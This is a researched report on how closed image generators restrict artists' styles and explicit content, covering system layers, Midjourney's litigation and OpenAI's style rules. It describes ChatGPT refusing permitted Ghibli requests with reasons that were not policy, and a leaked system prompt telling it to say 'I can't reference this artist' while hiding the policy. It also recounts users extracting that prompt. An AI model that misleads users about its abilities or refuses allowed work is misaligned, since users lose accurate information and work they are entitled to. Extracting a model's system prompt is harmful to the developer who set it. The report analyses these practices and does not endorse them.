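# What closed image generator developers claim about blocking artist styles and explicit content

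## What "blocked" can mean in an image generator

An image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. OpenAI, Adobe, Google, Midjourney and Microsoft all offer closed image generators. People use them through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets other software send requests), but the program stays on the company's computers. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

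All five companies say they restrict explicit images, and some say they restrict imitation of artists. "Blocked" can mean a rule, a refused request, a check on the finished image, filtering of the training images, or a change to the trained model. Users often cannot tell which of these measures they have encountered, although some leave the model fully able to make the image.

### From prompt to picture

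The core of an image generator is the model, a trained network that turns a prompt into a picture. OpenAI trained DALL·E 3, its 2023 image model, on pictures paired with captions. This kind of training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine what the model can produce. According to OpenAI's *Introducing 4o image generation*, a later model learned from online images and text how pictures relate to language and to each other.

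The public never uses the model on its own. It uses a system: the model plus a chat assistant, filters, classifiers and rules. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company's published account of the model's risks, tests and safeguards, lists the parts of one such system. A request went through them roughly like this:

1. The user wrote to ChatGPT, the chat assistant, which could decline or could write a fuller prompt of its own.
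2. Classifiers (programs that sort text or pictures into categories) looked for messages that broke OpenAI's policy, and blocklists caught particular words and names. ChatGPT's rewriting also took out the names of public figures and described branded objects in generic terms.
3. The model made a picture from the prompt that came through.
4. Another classifier examined the picture and could withhold it.
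5. The user received a picture or a refusal.

OpenAI's 2026 *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes much the same sequence, with more capable components. Language models check the request against policy before it reaches the image model. Another model, which OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies, then checks the text, any picture the user uploaded for editing, and the finished image.

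One model can be used in several systems. Outside testers used DALL·E 3 through both ChatGPT and the API, and OpenAI warned that the two sometimes had different safeguards and could give different results. A claim that "DALL·E 3 blocks" something could therefore be true for only one of them.

The line between model and system is also less clear than it was in 2023, when ChatGPT wrote a prompt and sent it to a separate image generator. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) explains that GPT-4o generates images in the same network that handles the conversation. A developer can train such a network to refuse a request, but its weights still hold the ability to draw the forbidden content.

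### Five kinds of restriction

A usage rule is a term or policy that forbids users from doing something. It changes nothing in the model's weights or the rest of the system, so if someone ignores it, they still get the picture, and the company can at most suspend the account later. In its Images 2.5 card, OpenAI distinguishes this kind of rule from a barrier in the system. It says sexual deepfakes "violate our usage policies", and that it separately has protections "to help prevent them from reaching users".

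Request refusal means declining, blocking or rewriting a prompt before the model generates an image. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a prompt that gets past the refusal still produces an image. When OpenAI announced that DALL·E 3 would decline requests for the styles of living artists, it said in the same passage that the model can produce images resembling some artists' work when their names are in the prompt. A company can also loosen a refusal without retraining the model. When image generation arrived in GPT-4o, OpenAI's head of model behaviour described such a policy change, away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas", in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*.

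Output classification is an automatic check of the finished picture. It can keep a forbidden picture from reaching the user, but only after the model has made it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that, before this check, the model made 685 forbidden pictures in 3,112 attempts with prompts written to draw them out. If the classifier misses a forbidden picture, or somebody switches the classifier off, the user gets the picture.

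Some safeguards act while the model generates an image. In DALL·E 3, when the classifier detected a sexually suggestive image, the system resubmitted the prompt to the model with a special flag, and the classifier steered the new image away from such content. The user saw an ordinary image and no error message. Both attempts used the same weights, so this steering is one of the checks around the model and stops working when those checks do.

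Training-data filtering removes pictures before the model learns from them, so switching off a check later cannot restore what they would have taught it. But the model may still produce what the filter was meant to prevent, because it can combine what it learned from other pictures. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that a developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data, and the model might still produce something that resembles him. Filters also miss some pictures, and the sure way to undo what the model learns from those is to train a new model without them, which is expensive.

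Weight-level removal, which researchers call concept erasure, changes a model after training so that it can no longer produce a concept. If it succeeds, the model can't produce the concept even if a filter fails or a copy of the model leaks. Success is hard to guarantee because, as Bogen and colleagues point out, nobody can cleanly locate and delete one piece of information in the weights as they would delete a row in a database. *SoK* (2025), a survey of such methods, reports that for language models, thorough removal often requires changing all of the weights, and that many methods only suppress the output. If removal fails, the concept stays in the weights, though it may be harder to reach.

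A single sentence from a developer can cover most of this list. Adobe writes that its Firefly models have safeguards "prior to training, during generation, at prompt, and during output" to prevent infringement and keep the results safe for commercial use. Adobe does not say in that sentence how much each safeguard contributes, or what protection would remain if one failed.

### Two requests, one restriction at a time

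Suppose a user asks for a harbour in the style of a living painter and then for a reclining nude, and only one restriction is active each time.

| Restriction | The painter's style | The nude |
|---|---|---|
| Usage rule | The picture arrives, unless the user obeys the rule and does not ask. | The same. |
| Request refusal | The painter's name triggers a refusal, or the assistant drops the name and the user gets a generic harbour. | The assistant declines, or rewrites the prompt and the user gets a clothed figure. |
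| Output classification | The model paints the harbour in the painter's style. If the check recognises the style, the user gets an error. | The model makes the nude. The check withholds it and the user gets an error. |
| Training-data filtering | The model has not seen the painter's works and paints a generic harbour, unless it picked up the style elsewhere. | The model has seen few nudes and tends to produce a clothed or badly drawn figure. |
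| Weight-level removal | The name no longer has its effect, and the user gets a generic harbour. | The user gets a clothed figure. |

The generic harbour appears in three rows. In one of them, the model could have produced the requested picture but never received the name. An error message is just as ambiguous, because it can come from a check before the model starts or after it finishes. Products also combine restrictions, so a chat assistant may decline a request that the model could not have carried out anyway. In all these cases, a user who doesn't get the picture learns very little about the model's weights.

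### Why a style is harder to delimit than nudity

People can usually tell whether a picture shows a naked body by looking at it. Some cases are doubtful (nudity in a medical setting gave OpenAI trouble in early versions of DALL·E 3), but people can label pictures as containing nudity or not, and a classifier can learn from those labels. Developers can use the same labels to filter training data and to check generated pictures.

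Style is harder to identify from a single picture. Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, define it as a set of elements that recur across an artist's work. They trained a classifier on paintings by 372 artists. It named the right artist for 72.8% of single pictures, and recognised 89.3% of the artists when it voted across a set of each artist's works. Most artists therefore have a recognisable style, but a check on one finished picture has weaker evidence to work with. Some of the artists the classifier missed also paint very much like their contemporaries.

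Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, examined this overlap more closely, using a score that researchers commonly rely on to judge whether a generated picture has an artist's style. A network reduces each picture to a list of numbers, and the score measures how closely two lists align. For each artist Frochte computed

*gap = w − c*

where *w* is the median score between the artist's own works and *c* is the highest median score between those works and the works of any other artist. A negative gap means that somebody else's pictures sit closer to the artist's than the artist's own do. This happened for 20 of 89 artists. The works of the Japanese painter Kawanabe Kyōsai scored 0.449 against each other and 0.534 against those of Tōshūsai Sharaku, which gives a gap of −0.085.

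The list of artists with negative gaps is uncertain, since each artist had only 10 to 27 works in the collection and the gap was clearly below zero for just three of the twenty. The overall rate is more reliable, and two larger collections show comparable rates when cut to the same size. The problem also appeared in generated pictures. For four artists with a positive gap, the intended artist ranked first in 88 of 95 pictures; for four with a negative gap, the intended artist ranked first in 1 of 92. Frochte could correct some of the causes, but the overlap between artists of the same tradition remained on all four networks he tried. The works were all out of copyright, so the score might distinguish living painters better or worse. Even so, an automatic check built on such a score would credit many pictures to the wrong person.

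Anyone who says that a system blocks a style would have to say which aspects of style they mean, because two pictures can match in texture and differ in composition. *The Art That Poses Back* (2026) compared imitations of contemporary artworks with the originals using five networks, which respond to different aspects, such as texture and colour, artistic movement, theme or composition.

Blocking an artist's name is easier than blocking a style, because a name is a string of letters that is easy to find. But the name and the style are only loosely connected. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025) compared pictures made with and without an artist's name in the prompt, and found that the name made less difference when the rest of the prompt was complex. How closely the pictures resembled the artist's real work varied between models. Removing a painter's works from the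 training data also does not remove everything that makes up the style, because artists borrow from each other and a model can learn a similar manner from the painter's followers and the predecessors they share.

The law does not set a boundary either. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1*, its 2024 report on digital replicas, the U.S. Copyright Office states that copyright "does not protect artistic style as a separate element of a work". Copyright covers the expression in a particular work and leaves ideas free for others. The Office adds that in most cases one cannot easily define the elements of a style apart from such a work. Google had argued to the Office that a law protecting style would inhibit creativity.

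Artists may still have a copyright claim if a picture "in the style of" their work copies protected parts of a specific piece. The US Copyright Office also points to unfair competition law and the right of publicity (a person's control over commercial use of their identity) as possible remedies. Its later report on AI training goes somewhat further, saying that stylistic imitation "may impact the creator's market" even where the output is not substantially similar to any one work, as quoted in Lowenstein Sandler's *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training*. The law firm notes that this reasoning appears neither in controlling case law nor in the Copyright Act.

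There is no agreed boundary, so each company sets its own. In 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office reported that OpenAI had designed DALL·E 3 to decline requests for the style of a living artist, while Microsoft let living artists ask for limits on images associated with their names. Microsoft's approach protects only artists who know about the option and request it.

### What an outsider can see

Someone with a website login or an API key can choose the prompts, upload pictures where the product allows it, and record the pictures and error messages that come back. They cannot see:

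- the weights, or whether the developer has altered them;
- the training pictures, or which ones a filter removed;
- the pictures that the model made and the system withheld.

The last of these matters a good deal for explicit content. OpenAI calculated that its checks on prompts and pictures would have stopped 658 of the 685 forbidden pictures in its test of Images 2.0. An outsider sending the same prompts would have seen refusals in those cases and had no reliable way to tell whether the model had made a picture first. The figure of 685 is public only because OpenAI published it. Researchers could run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, without the surrounding checks and count the forbidden pictures themselves.

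The results of outside tests of a closed product also depend on how and when testers access it. A result from the website may not hold for the API, and the company can change the prompt checks or replace the model between tests.

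## Rules for users that promise no technical barrier

Midjourney runs its image generator as a community in which pictures are public by default. Under its *Community Guidelines*, all content must be "Safe For Work", and users must not "create or attempt to create gore or adult content". Adult content includes nudity, sexualised imagery, fetishes, and people in showers or on toilets. Gore includes blood, severed limbs, and images of someone shooting or bombing another person. The rules also apply to pictures that users make in private, hide or later delete.

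Anyone who breaks the rules may get a warning, a time-out or a ban. Midjourney is stricter about its Editor, which users can apply to pictures of real people, and violations there lead to suspension or a ban without a refund. These penalties do not imply that the model is unable to generate forbidden pictures.

Midjourney separately says that its automatic moderation blocks "some text and image inputs", and warns that an input may break the rules even if the system accepts it. Midjourney could therefore still suspend someone for requesting a picture of a person in a shower, even if it generated the picture.

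Midjourney says in its guidelines that occasionally "prompts will unintentionally produce not safe for work content", and it asks users to "self-police" by deleting those pictures. This can happen only if the model makes such a picture and any check on the output misses it. Midjourney gives no rate, so this could be very rare, but the company would not need the instruction if it had removed the model's ability to make such pictures.

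The rules also make the block difficult to test. Even attempting to create adult content is a violation, so a researcher testing the nudity filter would break the rules with the first prompt. Midjourney also prohibits automated use, limits each person to one account and offers an API only in rare cases.

### Midjourney has no rule on artists' styles

Midjourney's guidelines do not mention artists' names or styles. The company tells users to "respect others' rights", but the sentences that follow are about private information. It also tells them not to repost other people's creations publicly without permission, which concerns copies of finished pictures.

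Midjourney's terms of service prohibit users from infringing intellectual property. This gives little protection to a painter who objects to imitation, because copyright does not cover style. A user who asks for a harbour in a living painter's style and gets an image that copies no particular painting has probably complied with the terms.

Midjourney made imitation easier in 2024 by introducing a style reference feature, which lets a user supply a picture and generate new images with a similar look. The user doesn't have to type the artist's name, so a blocklist of names would not affect this feature. In court papers, Midjourney (2025) presented the ability to work in many styles as something its models are supposed to learn, writing that they form "a generalized understanding of visual styles, objects, and compositions" from their training data.

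### What Midjourney admits in court

Those papers come from a lawsuit that the Disney and Universal film groups filed against Midjourney in a California federal court in June 2025, over pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and the Minions. *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) sets out their allegations. Midjourney filed its answer on 6 August 2025. In an answer, the defendant responds to the complaint paragraph by paragraph, admitting or denying each allegation or saying that it does not know whether it is true.

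The paragraphs about technical measures are unusually informative, because Midjourney had to respond to specific statements about its own system.

| Subject | Disney and Universal allege | Midjourney responds |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity and violence | Midjourney already uses technical measures to prevent some content. | Admits this for nudity and certain violent content. |
| Prompts | Midjourney has the right and ability to control prompts and to block subscribers who ask for infringing content. | Admits that it can moderate prompts. Denies the rest. |
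| The studios' characters | Midjourney has chosen not to use copyright protection measures. | Admits that it has not "affirmatively implemented" measures specific to the studios' works. Denies that it has to. |
| Repeat infringers | The terms allow Midjourney to cut them off, but this is "lip service". | Admits that it has the power. Denies the rest. |
| Training data | Midjourney selects what it trains on and could have left the studios' works out. | Denies the paragraph as a whole. |

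The admission about nudity confirms that Midjourney has some technical barrier as well as a rule, but does not identify the barrier. The studios cite an error message shown after a user submits a prompt, in which "the AI Moderator" is "unsure about this prompt" and might have become confused. They also quote the terms of service, under which Midjourney will block some text inputs automatically, and Midjourney admits that the quotation is accurate. All of this is consistent with Midjourney refusing requests. Neither the guidelines nor the answer mentions removing nudes from the training data or changing the model's weights.

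Elsewhere in the answer, Midjourney makes the stronger claim that it "prevents users from creating certain images", including nudity and hate speech. These measures must sometimes fail, though, because its guidelines include instructions for what users should do when such an image appears.

For the studios' characters, Midjourney relied on the rule alone, at least for still images. It defends this by arguing that it "cannot know" whether a picture infringes copyright until the owner complains and it learns how somebody is using the picture. People may draw a famous character for non-commercial fan art, experiments, or commentary and criticism. Midjourney says the studios should have used its takedown procedure to send it the addresses of specific pictures, which would have given the users a chance to respond.

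Disney and Universal reply, in effect, that the technology already exists. They allege that other AI services reject prompts that ask for the studios' characters and screen finished pictures for infringing material. Midjourney pleads that it doesn't know enough to admit or deny what other services do.

Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different tasks. A filter can check for Darth Vader much as it checks for nudity, but it cannot determine from the picture whether someone is making fan art or selling T-shirts, so it would block lawful pictures along with unlawful ones. Midjourney's objection is mainly about the lawful pictures its users could no longer make, and it does not show that a filter is impossible. An artist's style would be harder to filter than a character.

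The lawsuit also gives Midjourney a reason to describe its controls cautiously. One of the studios' theories is vicarious liability, under which a company is liable for its users' infringement if it could control the infringement and profited directly from it. The studios cite the nudity filter as proof of control, so if Midjourney publicly describes a strong filter for one kind of picture, it gives them evidence that it could build another.

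Even if the studios win completely, Midjourney's model might still be able to draw their characters. One part of the order they request would stop Midjourney from offering the image service "without appropriate copyright protection measures". *Did Midjourney just awaken the sleeping giant* (2025), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog about AI copyright suits, quotes a letter Universal sent before it sued. In it, Universal asked Midjourney to identify any "technological measures, filters, and other copyright protection measures" it had adopted. Midjourney could satisfy that part of an order by adding filters around an unchanged model. The studios also want the court to stop Midjourney from copying their works, which could affect how it trains later models.

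### Where the case stands

By mid-October 2026, the court had not decided whether Midjourney infringed anything. In November 2025, Judge John A. Kronstadt combined the case with a similar one from Warner Bros. for all purposes, including trial, according to the docket in PacerMonitor's *Warner Bros Entertainment Inc et al v Midjourney, Inc*. He also set a deadline of 19 August 2026 for private mediation, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Kronstadt order for Disney v. Midjourney to private mediation* (2025) reported. The litigation continued after that date.

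In July 2026 Midjourney asked for judgment on one part of the case, the claim that it contributed to infringement by its users. According to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026), Midjourney argues that an online service is not liable merely because some users exploit it to infringe, and that the studios do not allege that it actively encouraged them. Midjourney relies on *Cox*, a Supreme Court decision of March 2026 that limited the liability of internet service providers. The studios say that Midjourney misreads the decision and that it still allows claims about intentionally promoting infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The judge had not ruled on the motion by mid-October.

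If Midjourney wins this point, a rule for users becomes more useful to it, because it could point out that its terms forbid infringement and that it doesn't encourage anyone to break them. Midjourney would still face the claim that the company itself infringes.

On 29 September 2026, a magistrate judge in the case also approved a protocol for handing over training data, which outsiders normally never see (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image*, 2026). Midjourney must copy all the pictures and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model, along with their captions and metadata, into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers and experts control. A named person must declare under penalty of perjury that Midjourney left nothing out, and the studios can question that person.

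The studios' experts will then be able to check the models' training data, including whether it contains the studios' films. The public will learn only what comes out in court. The protocol deals with data, so it would not by itself show whether Midjourney has altered a model's weights after training.

### Google's and Microsoft's rules

Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, which covers its AI products generally, likewise forbids users to generate sexually explicit content, such as content for pornography or sexual gratification. The December 2024 version says Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons. Whether a nude breaks the rule can therefore depend on why somebody made it, which an automatic check of the picture cannot determine. The policy also forbids users to get around safety filters, which suggests that Google expects some to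 succeed.

Microsoft's Services Agreement covers many of its consumer products. The code of conduct in the 2023 version forbids users from publicly displaying inappropriate material, including nudity and pornography, or sharing it through the services. It also forbids attempts to "jailbreak" an AI system, meaning to bypass its restrictions through prompts.

Both companies tell users to respect other people's rights, but neither of these documents has a rule on artists' styles. Microsoft separately offers to limit images associated with living artists who ask for it, but the code of conduct doesn't mention this offer.

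### When the rule changes

Companies can also drop or tighten a restriction, and this sometimes shows what was behind it. With DALL·E 3 in 2023, OpenAI tried to block all pictures of public figures. When it released image generation in GPT-4o in March 2025, it wrote in the system card that it was not blocking pictures of adult public figures. It still blocked photorealistic pictures of public figures who are minors, and it let public figures opt out.

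When OpenAI restricted images of public figures in 2023, DALL·E 3 could already draw them. OpenAI's card for the model reported at the time that an early version could do so reliably, sometimes when the prompt only described a famous pop star. The later reversal alone does not prove that the ability already existed, because the model changed at the same time, and GPT-4o may have learned to draw particular people better than DALL·E 3 did.

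OpenAI did not relax its rules on sexual pictures of real people in the same way. In the March 2025 card, it still listed erotic content among the things it would try to block in pictures of public figures, and in the 2026 card for Images 2.5, it still treats sexual deepfakes as a violation of its usage policies. Neither statement establishes whether OpenAI allows other nudity, such as a painted nude of an imaginary person.

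Outsiders can learn more from a sudden change in what a generator blocks than from a change that comes with a new model. *A week after being sued by Disney, Midjourney launches video generator* (2025), from the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, describes a sudden change. On 20 June 2025, the blog's author used Midjourney's new video generator to make clips of the studios' animated characters. The next morning, a request for a video of Toothless and Hiccup, from *How to Train Your Dragon*, produced a warning that it might violate the terms of service. Midjourney continued to allow still images of such characters.

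Midjourney most likely changed the moderation rather than the video model, since it could hardly have trained a new model overnight. However, this is one person's test, and the moderator may not behave the same way every time.

The episode seems to conflict with Midjourney's answer, filed less than seven weeks later, in which the company admitted having no measures specific to the studios' works. The two can be reconciled, because the AI moderator may have been applying a general rule against infringement rather than a list of the studios' characters, and the studios' allegation was about the image service. If so, the wording of the admission is consistent with a filter that blocks the characters without naming them.

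Google made a similar change after Disney sent it a cease-and-desist letter in December 2025. Its image tools began to refuse requests for Disney characters that they had drawn easily before. TechRadar's *Disney just shut down AI image prompts for its characters* attributes this to tighter filters and reports that the refusals cite "concerns from third-party content providers". The change supports the studios' allegation that a developer can add such a barrier to an existing product. It also suggests that the underlying model can still draw the characters, and TechRadar notes that few prompt blocks are airtight.

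## Refusing requests for a living artist's style

Of the five developers, OpenAI has made the most specific claim about artists' styles. When it announced DALL·E 3 in 2023, it wrote that the model "is designed to decline requests" for an image in the style of a living artist. It used the same sentence in *DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT*, its post about adding the model to its chat assistant. The wording describes what OpenAI intended, without promising that every such request fails or that the model is unable to fulfil one. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, omits this qualification when it tells the public that DALL·E 3 "refuses to generate images in the style of living artists".

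OpenAI also let creators opt their images out of the training data for future image models. This could not affect DALL·E 3, which had already been trained.

### What OpenAI added to DALL·E 3

The DALL·E 3 system card has only a few sentences on artists' styles. OpenAI acknowledges that the model can imitate some artists' styles when a prompt names them. The company says it added a refusal for requests for a living artist's style and will maintain a blocklist of living artists' names, "which will be updated as required". Both measures apply to the request, and OpenAI does not mention changing the model or checking the finished picture for an artist's style.

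OpenAI does not publish the list or explain how an artist gets onto it. Someone has to add each name, so the list probably covers famous artists better than obscure ones. The model's training data probably includes less work by obscure artists, which makes this gap less serious.

The same card describes much more work on pictures of public figures. OpenAI combined refusals, a longer blocklist, rewritten prompts and a classifier that checked the finished picture, then tested the result on 500 prompts from an early trial that were likely to produce a public figure. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, the image component refused another 29.0%, and about 0.7% still produced a public figure. OpenAI reports no such test for artists' styles, so outsiders don't know how often the refusal worked.

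The passage ends with two pictures of a cat. One used the prompt "A Picasso-inspired cat with abstract features and bright, bold colors", and the other used the same description without the painter's name. Picasso died in 1973, so a refusal limited to living artists would not have stopped the first prompt. OpenAI doesn't comment on the pair, but the second prompt looks a lot like what ChatGPT was apparently instructed to write.

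### How ChatGPT replaced artists' names

A system prompt is text that a developer puts before a conversation to tell a chat model how to behave. In October 2023, users found that ChatGPT would print its instructions for DALL·E 3 if they asked. The news site The Decoder published them in full in *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation*, and Willison (2023), a software developer, posted the rule about artists on his blog on 7 October. OpenAI had not confirmed the text when The Decoder published it, but ChatGPT gave the same wording to different accounts, which would be unlikely if it had made the instructions up.

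The rule told ChatGPT not to create images in the style of artists whose last work was less than 100 years old, with Picasso and Frida Kahlo as examples. It could refer to older artists, such as van Gogh and Klimt, by name. If a user named a more recent artist, ChatGPT was supposed to write the prompt for the image model as follows:

1. Replace the name with three adjectives that capture key aspects of the style.
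2. Add an artistic movement or era associated with the artist.
3. Mention the artist's main medium.

If a user had asked for a harbour in the style of Kahlo, ChatGPT might have sent the model a prompt for a vivid, symbolic, dreamlike harbour, influenced by Surrealism and painted in oils. That prompt would have described something like Kahlo's style without naming her.

The picture's resemblance to a Kahlo would depend on how much of her style a few words can convey, and three adjectives and a movement also describe many other painters. But the instructions also called for prompts of more than three sentences, and *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* found that an artist's name makes less difference in a complex prompt, so removing Kahlo's name may have changed the picture less than one would expect.

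If ChatGPT followed these instructions, "decline" was only partly accurate, because the user still got a picture and ChatGPT withheld only the artist's name from the image model. The instructions also told ChatGPT to say "I can't reference this artist" if asked, and not to mention the policy. A user could easily take "can't" to mean that the model lacked the ability, although OpenAI had said otherwise in its system card.

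A later rule in the same text covered any "creative professional or studio". It required ChatGPT to replace the name with a description of the style, or delete the name if ChatGPT could not identify whose it was. The next sentence prohibited any reference to the artist's or studio's style. These instructions conflict, so ChatGPT's answers may well have varied between requests.

These rules describe ChatGPT in the autumn of 2023 and may not apply to anything OpenAI has released since.

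### "Living", "artist" and "in the style of"

In March 2025, in the system card for GPT-4o image generation, OpenAI again acknowledged that its model can imitate artists' styles and again said that it refuses requests for a living artist's style. OpenAI called this "a conservative approach with this version" while it learned how the creative community used the tool, which left room to relax the rule later. This time OpenAI did not mention a blocklist. It doesn't say which of the system's checks enforces the rule on artists, and it gives test results for erotic content but not for styles.

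Neither card defines the terms of the rule, and each of them leaves something out.

OpenAI's published rule covers only the styles of living artists, so it excludes artists who died recently, even though their estates may still own the copyright in every painting. In the United States and the European Union, copyright generally lasts for 70 years after the artist's death. The system prompt from 2023 was broader and also covered Picasso and Kahlo. OpenAI's card did not mention the restriction that turned a user's request for a Picasso into a general description.

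"Artist" could mean only painters, or it could include photographers, architects and fashion designers. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT 4o image generation Hitting the "content policies" restrictions on literally EVERYTHING*, a user complained about a blocked request. Another user replied that the request had named Alex Webb, a living photographer, and that the rule on living artists explained the block. If so, OpenAI's system counts photographers as artists. But this was one user's explanation, and ChatGPT may have blocked the request for a different reason.

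OpenAI says the refusal triggers when someone "attempts to generate" a picture in a living artist's style. This wording describes what the user asks for, and may not cover how the finished picture looks. A user who asks for thick brushstrokes and acid colours has not obviously made that attempt, even if the result looks like a particular painter's work. GPT-4o also accepts pictures as input, and OpenAI does not say how the refusal treats a request that contains no name.

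### Studio Ghibli and the style of a studio

OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generation on 25 March 2025. Within days, users found that the rule did not stop them from turning their photographs and famous memes into scenes that looked like the films of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind *Spirited Away*. OpenAI largely encouraged this, Fortune (2025) reported, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, changed his profile picture on X to a Ghibli-style portrait.

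Hayao Miyazaki, the studio's co-founder and best-known director, was alive, so the pictures seemed to be exactly what OpenAI had just said it would refuse. 404 Media's *Hayao Miyazaki, Who Said AI Is ‘Insult to Life Itself’* recalled a 2016 documentary in which he said of AI that he "would never wish to incorporate this technology" into his work.

OpenAI responded in a statement to reporters that it continued to "prevent generations in the style of individual living artists" but permitted "broader studio styles", which people had used for "inspired original fan creations". The news site Mashable then asked ChatGPT to turn an uploaded picture into a Miyazaki-style animation, and ChatGPT refused, according to a Mashable article reposted by Tech Trends Global (2025). OpenAI did not answer Mashable's questions about whether it had a licence from Studio Ghibli or had trained on the studio's films.

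Developers could reasonably treat a studio differently from a living artist. Many people draw an animated film, so its look does not belong to one person in the way a painter's style might. Blocking every studio's style would also stop a lot of harmless fan art.

The distinction works badly for Ghibli, though, because so many people associate the studio's look with Miyazaki. A picture in the studio's style will often satisfy someone who wanted Miyazaki's. Refusing requests that named him therefore did little to stop people from imitating the films he directed. The many Ghibli-style pictures people made also show that OpenAI had not removed this look from the model, either by filtering the training data or by changing the weights.

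The 2023 system prompt told ChatGPT to replace the names of studios as well as people. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has opened the floodgates for ChatGPT to make previously banned images* described studio styles as newly available, so OpenAI had probably loosened its rule. The table compares what OpenAI published with the system prompt.

| Name in the request | DALL·E 3 card, October 2023 | DALL·E 3 system prompt, October 2023 | OpenAI's statement, March 2025 |
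|---|---|---|---|
| A living painter | The system refuses. | ChatGPT replaces the name with a description. | OpenAI prevents it. |
| Picasso or Kahlo | No restriction mentioned. | ChatGPT replaces the name with a description. | No restriction mentioned. |
| Van Gogh or Klimt | No restriction mentioned. | ChatGPT may use the name. | No restriction mentioned. |
| An animation studio | No restriction mentioned. | ChatGPT replaces the name with a description. | OpenAI permits it. |

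ChatGPT still refused some requests for Ghibli pictures, and reporters drew the wrong conclusion. The Decoder first reported that ChatGPT appeared to have disabled the style, because users were getting copyright warnings. In its own tests, some requests then led to a warning and others to a picture. It updated the article, now titled *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*, and suggested that the warnings might come from the language model's behaviour rather than a deliberate restriction. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*, took the refusal described in the system card to mean that the trend was over, but OpenAI's statement contradicts this.

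A chat model can evidently refuse a request that its developer allows and give a reason that is not the developer's policy, so a few refusals are weak evidence of what the rule is. The refusal of Mashable's Miyazaki request is also weak evidence, although it is consistent with what OpenAI said.

### What OpenAI's later documents leave out

OpenAI has released several image models since then but has said much less about artists. OpenAI's *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025), the December launch post for Images 1.5, promotes preset styles and dozens of filters without mentioning living artists. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0, from April, does not mention artists' styles either.

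In the September 2026 card for Images 2.5, OpenAI breaks down its test results by policy area. The areas include sexual content, hate, violence, extremism, self-harm and political content, plus a catch-all category that covers religious figures and compromising depictions of real people, among other things. OpenAI does not list artists' styles or copyright under any of them.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "attempts to infringe on intellectual property rights of others" but contain no rule on styles. We can infer little about the refusal from this absence, because OpenAI's user guidance had no such rule when the refusal was recent either. In July 2025, four months after the Ghibli statement, OpenAI told users in *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* to respect intellectual property, but did not mention living artists. OpenAI seems to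 have left the restriction to the system, without a matching rule for users.

The 2026 system cards don't mention artists' styles, though both earlier cards had a passage on them. One possible explanation is that the newer cards cover less in general. For example, the March 2025 card had a long section on bias in pictures of people, and neither of the 2026 cards has one. OpenAI also writes that the safeguards for Images 2.0 rest on "the same foundations" as those for Images 1.5, and that Images 2.5 builds on Images 2.0 in the same way, so the refusal may have carried over.

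OpenAI may also have dropped or narrowed its refusal of requests for a living artist's style. The company had called its approach conservative and tied it to one version of the product. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, its head of model behaviour wrote that it was a matter of "when (not if!)" the policies would evolve.

These documents do not establish whether Images 2.5 refuses requests for a living artist's style. Anyone who cites the refusal as a feature of Images 2.5 is relying on a statement OpenAI made in March 2025 about an earlier model. An outsider could test the model with artists' names, but the current usage policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing", and the Ghibli refusals did not reliably reflect policy.

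### Why Firefly removed "Picasso" from prompts

It is hard to tell whether Adobe's Firefly blocks a name or has not learned it. A September 2024 Adobe help page says that if a prompt includes a famous person, company or branded item that is not available in Adobe Stock, Adobe's marketplace for stock pictures, Firefly "won't be able to use this information to generate an image". Adobe Stock is also a main source of Firefly's training pictures, so it sounds as if the model has not learned what these people and products look like. Adobe does not mention artists there.

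In July 2024, however, a user uploaded a sketch of a cat to Firefly and asked for a painting in the style of van Gogh, then of Picasso. Both times Firefly showed a notice, which the user made the title of a post on Adobe's community forum, *One or more words may not meet User Guidelines and were removed* (2024). Firefly accepted the same request with "Rembrandt" or "Miro".

Two "Community Experts" on the forum gave different explanations. Kevin Stohlmeyer wrote that Firefly is not trained on trademarked names such as Van Gogh and Picasso. The other thought Adobe was applying its own ethical code, and that Firefly essentially ignores any person's name. This expert also tried the prompt with Miró's name and got an arty cat that did not look like Miró's work. The original user later added that "cubism" worked in place of "Picasso".

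These reports come from a handful of people and cover a few prompts, and the experts' replies are not statements by Adobe. Still, the observations fit one of the two explanations better than the other.

| Observation | If Firefly had not learned the artist | If a filter checked the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A notice reports removed words for "Picasso" and "van Gogh". | Does not account for the notice. | Accounts for it directly. |
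| "Rembrandt" and "Miro" bring no notice. | Fits, but so would a notice-free prompt for any artist. | Fits a list of particular names, and not a filter that reports every person's name. |
| The Miró cat does not look like a Miró. | Fits well. | Fits only if Firefly ignored the name without showing the notice. |
| "Cubism" works where "Picasso" does not. | Fits if Firefly had learned the movement but not the painter. | Fits a filter that looks for names and leaves movements alone. |

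The notice is the strongest evidence. A model that had never learned about Picasso would still receive the word and make some picture from it. To show users a notice that the word was deleted, the system must have read the prompt, recognised the word and removed it. If the users described the notice accurately, Firefly had a prompt filter in July 2024.

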